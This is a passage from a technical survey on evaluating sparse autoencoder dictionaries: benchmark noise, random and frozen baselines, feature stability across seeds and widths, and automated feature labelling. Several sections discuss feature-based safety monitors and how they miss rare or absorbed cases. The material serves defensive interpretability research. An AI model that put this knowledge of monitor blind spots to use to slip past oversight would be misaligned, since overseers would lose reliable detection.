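Automated interpretability had a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Sparse probing with one feature had a standard deviation of 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035. The threshold for sae-probes with one feature is only 0.004. TPP with ten features removed had a standard deviation of 0.010, and its threshold of 0.039 is higher than its average score of 0.025.

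Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs per dictionary it becomes

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

or about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its own formula.) The value of s also depends on the dictionary. On a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features, one-feature probing had a standard deviation of 0.004 instead of 0.009, so it is safer to measure s on the dictionary in question than to copy it from a table.

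These thresholds apply to two particular dictionaries. Comparing two designs is harder, because retraining the same design from another seed also changes its scores. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. For one-feature sparse probing, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance in scores and the variant for 5%. Only seven of 34 scores clearly reflected the variant: four core measures, sae-probes with one feature and with five, and RAVEL's combined score. Different tests' rankings of the variants were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four dictionaries that differed a lot. A paper that reports a small improvement from one training run per design therefore gives a tool builder little reason to switch designs.

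### Whether the scores follow quality

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this in two ways, starting with whether scores rise as a dictionary trains. Most scores improved throughout the training of four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each. But TPP fell in all four when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR fell in two of the four even at its standard setting of ten. A falling score doesn't by itself show that a test is flawed. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption also gets worse with training, so a test that detected absorption would correctly show a decline.

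The other check is harder to explain away because the true concepts in its data are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the concepts belong to parent-child hierarchies, some are correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 features on this data, paired each feature with a different concept, and measured each dictionary's true quality by the average cosine similarity of its pairs.

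Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks whose concepts were common enough for the dictionary to learn. But they were poor at distinguishing the better dictionaries from one another. With 16 features, nearly all of these dictionaries scored above 0.99 on single concepts, while their true similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP's correlation with true quality was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 with 500 features removed, so better dictionaries tended to score worse there. Even at SCR's standard setting, a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

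Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR at its standard setting is weaker because it rests mostly on the perfect dictionary's low ranking and on a small experiment with variants of the synthetic data. That experiment used five dictionaries per variant, and the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants. Still, a test that can rank a flawed dictionary above a perfect one is a poor basis for choosing between dictionaries.

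The most reliable task-based test was sae-probes. On the four dictionaries that differed a lot, its scores varied five to seven times as much between dictionaries as between checkpoints, compared with about three to four times for ordinary sparse probing. The ratio for reconstruction error was higher, at 14, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether features match concepts. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the concepts poorly. Packing the same concepts into fewer dimensions made these dictionaries explain even more variance and match the concepts even less well.

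SynthSAEBench is easy in one respect, because every concept is a single direction by construction. The best dictionaries still detected their matched concepts with an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974. Nobody knows how closely the benchmark's hierarchies and correlations resemble those in a language model, so a good score on it is weaker evidence about a dictionary than a bad score.

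### Which part of the dictionary a score tests

Chanin also damaged a real Gemma Scope dictionary on purpose. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each feature had another feature's direction. Another version had random weights and a threshold that kept L0 the same.

| Dictionary | Sparse probing, 5 features | sae-probes, 5 features | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
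| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Both kinds of probing and automated interpretability use only the coefficients, so shuffling the decoder did not change their results. These tests can support a monitor, which also uses coefficients, but they provide no evidence for a tool that steers with decoder directions. RAVEL, SCR and TPP all detected the shuffling. A user who drops SCR and TPP is left with RAVEL as the only audited test that examines individual decoder directions. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for Gemma-2-2B, so that user would have to build their own test to steer a different model.

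Random weights (bottom row) scored 74% on probing, where guessing would score about 50%, because among 16,000 random features a few will correlate with almost any concept. A probing score of 80% is therefore only six points better than random weights.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took this idea further by training dictionaries with one part held at or near random values. They used three designs:

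- In the frozen-decoder design, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the dictionary learns.
- In the soft-frozen design, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- In the frozen-encoder design, the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The team trained these on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens, alongside normal dictionaries with the same data and settings. Their headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained dictionaries on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-feature probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that test, however, and no single baseline did so well on all of them. These are the full results for BatchTopK at an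 L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained dictionary on one-feature probing but did much worse on RAVEL. This is expected from the shuffled-decoder result, since probing doesn't use the decoder and this design's encoder learns freely. The best version drew its decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they weren't purely random. The soft-frozen design matched the trained dictionary on RAVEL but lost 13 points on five-feature probing. Across two models and three layers, trained dictionaries were significantly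 better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Most of these results therefore fall short of a match, but the gaps are small for dictionaries whose training was so severely restricted.

The label scores are closer, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features in a single run. When Chanin scored 200 features with a similar method, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise.

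### What the soft-frozen baseline proves

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen dictionary can't have learned the model's true directions, because its features almost never start close enough to align exactly with them. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of 73,728 random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

But it can point a long way towards one. Let r be a feature's starting direction and f a concept's direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The direction

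$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length one and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity to the concept is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. So the soft-frozen design leaves room for a lot of learning in the decoder, and it doesn't restrict the encoder at all. Its good scores do not show that training learned nothing.

The team also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits a feature's cosine with a perpendicular concept to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and one-feature probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64. This supports their narrower conclusion that a good score does not guarantee that a feature's direction is correct. This conclusion matters most for steering, because adding such a feature's direction to the activation would mostly add a random vector.

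The experiment doesn't show that ordinary trained dictionaries are near-random too. The team did find that most decoder directions in a JumpReLU dictionary were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They hypothesize that training may rely on small adjustments to a random dictionary.

Their synthetic experiment tests this more directly, using activations made from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each dictionary the right width and L0, and counted a concept as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. When some concepts were much more common than others, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common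 ones. TopK recovered 43%. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

It would be a mistake to choose TopK on this basis, because its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where TopK dictionaries with frozen parts were again competitive with the trained one. The ranking of designs also seems to depend on the training settings. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their settings on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs, Matryoshka matched the concepts best. The results still show that a dictionary can explain 71% of the variance and miss most of the concepts, particularly the rare ones that a safety monitor might need.

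### Dictionaries for random models

The scores can also look good when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of open Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. They had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, although the trained weights scored noticeably better in the smallest.

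Dictionaries trained on a random network can still learn features that are easy to label, probably because text has structure of its own. The network gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, so a dictionary can learn an easily labeled feature for that token. In a control where each occurrence got fresh random noise instead, the label scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract, while in random models most features stayed tied to one token or a few. The researchers say that dictionaries for trained models may well capture learned computation, even though the average label score fails to show it. Karvonen and colleagues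 ran a similar check on Pythia-1B with the wider suite and found that dictionaries for the trained model scored significantly higher on most tests, with the exception of TPP. A good label score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

All these tests average over many features or concepts, and a tool may need only one. The reference dictionary for GPT-2 small's name-completion task shows how to test for a specific use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should continue with "Mary". Each reference direction is an average activation with the overall average subtracted:

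$$u_{Mary} = E[x \mid \text{name} = \text{Mary}] - E[x]$$

The reference dictionary then provides a standard for three tests: whether the model can still do the task when the reconstruction replaces the activation, whether it loses the ability when only the reconstruction error remains, and whether a user can change one attribute without disturbing the others. To change Mary to John with the reference dictionary, one adds u_John − u_Mary to the activation. For an SAE, the experimenters allowed two feature changes, usually removing one feature and adding another. They counted how often the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a prompt that contained the other name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an edit that replaced nearly all of it would succeed without separating the attributes.

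Ordinary ReLU dictionaries trained on the task were much worse than the reference at these edits, even though their reconstructions preserved performance on the task well. TopK dictionaries came close to the reference, as did gated dictionaries, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse.

The tests differ in how many features they can use, which may explain why the soft-frozen design scores well on RAVEL despite that last result. RAVEL trains a mask that picks which coefficients to copy from the whole dictionary, so many poor directions can add up to a good edit. With only two features, each direction has to be good on its own. For a tool that will steer with one feature, a test that uses one or two is the better guide.

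### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first here, and a dictionary that fails one doesn't need the rest.

1. Measure explained variance, the share of features that are never active, and the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted, all on the kind of text the tool will read. This can rule out a broken dictionary or one trained on unsuitable text. A good result rules out very little, as the Matching Pursuit dictionaries show.

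2. For a new design, train on SynthSAEBench before training on a language model. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. A design that can't find concepts that are single directions by construction is unlikely to find them in a real model. Users of published dictionaries can skip this step.

3. Score each candidate at least three times with sae-probes, and with RAVEL if the model is Gemma-2-2B, then calculate the threshold from the spread. This rules out choosing a dictionary because of noise in the test. To choose between designs, train each from several seeds as well.

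4. Repeat the scoring with the decoder shuffled, and again with random weights at the same L0. Neither control needs a training run. If shuffling leaves a score unchanged, that score can't justify using the decoder directions. The random weights show how much of the score comes from having thousands of features to choose from.

5. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours per dictionary on one A100 GPU. If a baseline equals the candidate on some test, that test provides no evidence that the part held at random learned anything useful. For a tool that relies on labels, also train a dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights, to find out whether the labels merely describe the text.

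6. Collect labelled examples of the concept the tool needs, and compare the best one or two features with a linear probe for detection or a difference in means for editing. Check whether the feature's misses cluster on particular words, which would suggest absorption. This can rule out a dictionary that does well on average but has no usable feature for this concept. It's the most important step after the first, and a tool builder who is short of time should skip the others before this one.

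## Checking whether a feature survives retraining or resizing

Suppose a tool builder finds a feature that detects the concept they need almost as well as a linear probe does. The feature comes from one training run at one chosen width. If another run with a new seed doesn't produce it, the feature may depend more on the autoencoder's random initialization than on the model being studied. Any attribution graph or steering result built on the feature would have the same weakness.

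### Estimating the chance that a feature reappears

The check compares the original dictionary with several new ones:

1. Train the dictionary again N times with the same data and settings but a new seed each time.
2. In each new dictionary, find the decoder direction most similar to the original feature's.
3. Count the feature as found if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7.
4. Divide the number of runs that found it by N.

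For feature i with decoder direction d, the estimated chance of reappearing is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. But it is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because directions with that similarity are about 46 degrees apart.

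The nearest-match rule in step 2 can match several original features to the same partner. One-to-one matching gives each feature a different partner, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, but it takes much more computation. The choice makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

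Comparing public dictionaries can't always replace training new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

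Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small and found that a feature had, on average, about a 0.75 chance of reappearing in another run. This means an average run matches about 75% of another run's features, so the two figures measure the same kind of quantity, although the experiments differed in several ways.

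| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 small |
| Activations | An MLP block | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Width | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| Rule for a match | Encoder row and decoder direction both pick the same partner, each with similarity of at least 0.7 | Decoder direction has similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Average share matched | 30% | 75% |

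Width accounts for some of the gap. On the small model Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found 42% of features shared at a dictionary width of 32,768, and the share fell as the width increased.

The matching rule can matter even more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both rules to the same dictionaries, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features matched by decoder direction alone, but fewer than 2% passed the strict rule. The effect is probably smaller in well-trained dictionaries for language models. For Pythia-160M at 32,768 features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features at layer 7 reappeared in at least 95% of runs. The average share matched was therefore at least 54%, compared with 42% under the strict rule. That comparison isn't clean either, because the two teams trained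 on different activations and text.

The matching rule should fit the part of the dictionary that the tool uses. A monitor depends on the encoder row, so a matching decoder direction does not show that the new feature would raise the same alarms.

### What the unstable features contain

In the GPT-2 experiment, most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated chance of reappearing is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

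The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones.

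The team tested how much each group matters by setting features to zero. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency. Even so, removing the unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly and harmed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Stable features therefore account for most of what the reconstruction preserves. These results are averages over many features, so they don't show that any particular unstable feature is useless.

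One explanation for the instability is that different runs divide the same region of activation space differently. If the directions of 20 concepts all lie in one plane, any two features that point in different directions within the plane can span it, so two runs can both capture the plane without agreeing on a single direction. An artificial test of this case used 80 ordinary concepts and 20 in a shared plane, in 32 dimensions. Features for the ordinary concepts reappeared almost every time, while those for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

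The GPT-2 dictionaries partly fit this explanation. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among other runs' unstable features. But this shared region is too large for a tool builder to use it to find one missing concept. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the features use, was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. The researchers say their results support the mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable feature. Curved concepts are another possible source.

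Checking whether features reappear can also reveal a failure that label scores don't show. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but their labels could still score well. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that features without a match can have good labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1.

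### What a few extra runs can show

Few teams can train 96 dictionaries. If a feature's true chance of reappearing is p, the probability of finding it in all of n new runs is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| New runs, all of which found the feature | Lowest plausible chance of reappearing |
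|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Five successes out of five therefore support only a chance above about 0.55, and five failures support only a chance below about 0.45. It takes 59 successes in a row to show that one feature meets Gerasimov and colleagues' standard for stability. Korznikov's team needed 12 hours per dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and at that rate 59 runs would take about a month on one A100 GPU.

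Five runs may be more informative than the bound suggests. If most features reappear either nearly always or almost never, as in GPT-2, one that appears in all five runs probably belongs to the first group. This assumes the new dictionary behaves like the GPT-2 ones. Searching many features for stable ones also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. A feature with a 0.5 chance of reappearing in each run passes all five about 3% of the time, so about 31 of 1,000 such features would pass. The builder should therefore choose the feature before running the check.

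### A consistency score for the whole dictionary

Estimating the average for a dictionary is much cheaper, because every run provides thousands of comparisons. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose reporting such an average alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score for two dictionaries of n features is the mean similarity under the best one-to-one matching M:

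$$\text{PW-MCC}(D,D') = \frac{1}{n}\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(d_i,d'_j)\right|$$

The team found that two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate. Matching their largest dictionaries, which had 65,536 features, took a few hours on a multi-core CPU.

TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This score is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that runs have in common. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass the usual threshold. The researchers also chose each design's settings to maximize the score, so an untuned dictionary may do worse.

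The average can hide poor results for rare features. Pairs that were active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common pairs. Developers of a monitor for a rare behaviour should therefore report the result for the feature it uses, or at least for features of similar frequency.

A synthetic experiment shows that the score can also be low for a dictionary that has found the right concepts. With 160 features for 80 true concepts, the best-matching feature for each concept had an average similarity of 0.95 to that concept, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Because there were spare features, each run could learn a different good version of the same concept.

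The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Gerasimov's ReLU dictionary had almost no unstable features at an L0 of 62, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at an L0 of 64. Song's ReLU dictionaries had more rare, inconsistent features, which lowered their average, but this doesn't explain why the other teams' results differed. A tool builder can't assume that either design will be stable without measuring it.

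### Ways to make dictionaries more stable

More training data helps features survive retraining, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed the strict matching rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million.

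These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. More data doesn't completely solve the problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

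Changing the selection rule can also reduce instability. In the GPT-2 comparison, JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 and TopK with an L0 of 80 both explained 90% of the variance, but 4% of JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 12% of TopK features.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The share of active features that passed the strict rule across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the features died. At an L0 of 40, the number of active features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features still rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so the improvement is not due only to having fewer active features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of about 1,700 features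 to check.

A team that has already trained several dictionaries can combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest chance of reappearing, and briefly trained the combined dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and scored similarly on SAEBench. Some features became less reproducible during this final training, which suggests that less reproducible features can still help reconstruction. Pooling favours common features, so a safety team should confirm that the selection hasn't discarded a rare feature it needs.

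Dictionaries from different training runs can learn similar feature directions but activate different features on the same token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) matched the features of independently trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and compared which ones were active on each token. The matched directions had a mean similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 0.40, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With 40 active features per run, about 23 were shared. Comparing active features is a more relevant test for a monitor than comparing directions, because a monitor relies on whether a feature is active.

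Nelson and colleagues tried three changes. Allowing negative coefficients, so that one feature can represent both ends of a contrast, raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40 features, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Adding a penalty on similar directions among features likely to be active together lowered the overlap to 0.53. Also adding a more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 0.38. The full combination had been almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but that stability did not carry over to a language model.

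### Whether larger dictionaries keep the same features

Another way to test a feature is to change the autoencoder's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue on two grounds that features are not canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list of concepts that do not break down into smaller ones.

The first experiment added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error because they supplied information it had missed. Features with a close match tended to increase the error because they duplicated information already in the dictionary.

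The second experiment trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one. Many directions turned out to be combinations, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues attribute this to the reward for sparsity, which favours combined features such as "blue square". They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

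Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the opposite bet. They assume that a model builds each activation from a sparse set of basic concepts, which they call atoms. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with the right L0 recovers the most common atoms, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them. An atom that occurs with probability p is certain to be recovered by a dictionary of m features if

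$$p \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of the probabilities of all atoms beyond the m most common. T(m) is also the average number of those rarer atoms present in an input. If that number were 0.5 and C were 1, the guarantee would cover only atoms present in at least half of all inputs. The proof therefore promises little about rare concepts, although simulated dictionaries recovered many more atoms than it guarantees.

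The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep many of the smaller ones' features. To test this, the researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the figure was at most 15%.

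The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. In one experiment, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the test words beginning with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 features, 24% at 2,048 features and 95% at 131,072. Low L0 was probably the main cause of this dip. The researchers had raised L0 from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, and the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the higher L0 too.

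Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Leask's team found new features in larger dictionaries, which Peng's team would also expect if small dictionaries hold only the most common atoms. The two teams disagree about combinations such as "blue square". Leask's team expects larger dictionaries to learn more of them, while Peng's team expects them to separate once both width and L0 are high enough. Dorrell's proof about the "dog" and "labrador" features doesn't settle this, because it assumes an L1 penalty. Peng's theory instead fixes the number of available features at the true value, so using fewer has no advantage.

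The theory is promising, but it doesn't yet justify treating the features in a language model's dictionary as indivisible units. The team hasn't tested it on residual streams, where most interpretability tools work. For a parent and child concept, the proof establishes only when each feature is active. The child's decoder direction can still contain any negative amount of the parent's, which would matter to anyone steering with it.

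In Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the share of stable features fell from 68% to 51% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, but their number tripled, from about 11,200 to 33,400. A larger dictionary may well contain more reproducible features, but a feature picked from it at random is less likely to be one of them.

### What a reproducible feature can still get wrong

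A feature can reappear in every run and still have the wrong label. Song and colleagues found that closely matched features received similar labels, with an average similarity of 8.3 out of 10, but similar labels can both be wrong. For example, Dorrell's foreign-word feature would probably reappear in new runs on the same data and again get a label that fails on French.

Retraining is also a poor test for faults that the training objective rewards, such as absorption, because new seeds tend to produce the same gaps. A monitor could miss the same words in all five runs, and the builder would find those misses only by testing the monitor on labelled examples.

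## Naming features and using them as detectors

The features in a newly trained dictionary have no labels. A safety team that wants to detect requests for harmful instructions must first find out which of the dictionary's thousands or millions of features respond to such requests. The usual method is to have a language model write a short label for every feature, search the labels, and raise an alarm whenever the chosen feature is active. This fails if the label is wrong, and it can fail even with a correct label, because a feature may be active only on harmful requests and still miss most of them.

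### How a language model labels a feature

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for writing and scoring labels. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens each that activated it, with the active tokens marked and their coefficients listed. The explainer replied with a short description. At their prices, labelling a million features cost about $200.

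The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. If it sees only the strongest activations, its label tends to be concise and specific but often fails to describe the weaker ones. Passages drawn evenly from every level of activation can lead to a label that is too broad to be useful. Rare features are even harder to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in an average layer were never active in the sample, so the explainer had no examples of them. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, the figure was 1%. A team looking for a rare kind of misuse should therefore collect activations on text that contains it. A team with labelled examples can also skip the explainer's labels and pick the feature that best separates the examples, which is one way to choose features for steering.

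A second language model, the scorer, then tests the label. In simulation scoring, it uses the label to predict the feature's coefficient on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true coefficients. In detection scoring, it uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

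### Why label scores rarely reflect missed cases

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. The passages with high coefficients in a scoring test mostly measure precision. If the label is "living rooms" and all the strongest passages mention living rooms, a strong activation is good evidence that a passage mentions one. Recall depends on passages that mention a living room while the feature is inactive. The test can include these only in its sample of inactive passages, which testers usually draw at random.

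Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the feature is active on half of those. The feature then misses the concept in one passage in 2,000, and a test with 100 random inactive passages will include none of these misses about 95% of the time. The label can therefore get a perfect score even though the feature misses half of the passages that fit the label.

Paulo and colleagues point out that detection scoring measures both precision and recall, which is true when the label is used to predict whether the feature is active. A monitor instead uses the feature to predict whether the concept is present. The label's precision then becomes the feature's recall, and random inactive passages are a weak test of it.

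Scores for single features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features, and counted anything below 0.5 as poor. When only the choice of passages changed, detection scoring had a reliability of 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, and none of the four methods they tried exceeded 0.35. Under simulation and detection scoring, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

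This is compatible with Chanin's finding that a dictionary's average label score barely changes between runs, since the noise in single features averages out. But label scores of 0.95 and 0.85 in one run aren't a good reason to choose the higher-scoring feature. Comparing labels from several runs doesn't reveal this noise, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the labels remained similar even when their scores changed a lot. Partly random dictionaries can also get high scores.

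### How often features miss similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly for missed cases. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. To estimate it, they collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar passages, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label could not lower the estimate.

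Most features in a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features did well. But among the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only 6% of the group. Each feature was tested on ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23 features that scored a fifth or less. The label score is little help in finding these features, because its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

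The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human raters judged 62 that had failed to activate their feature, along with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the activating ones indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than the passages.

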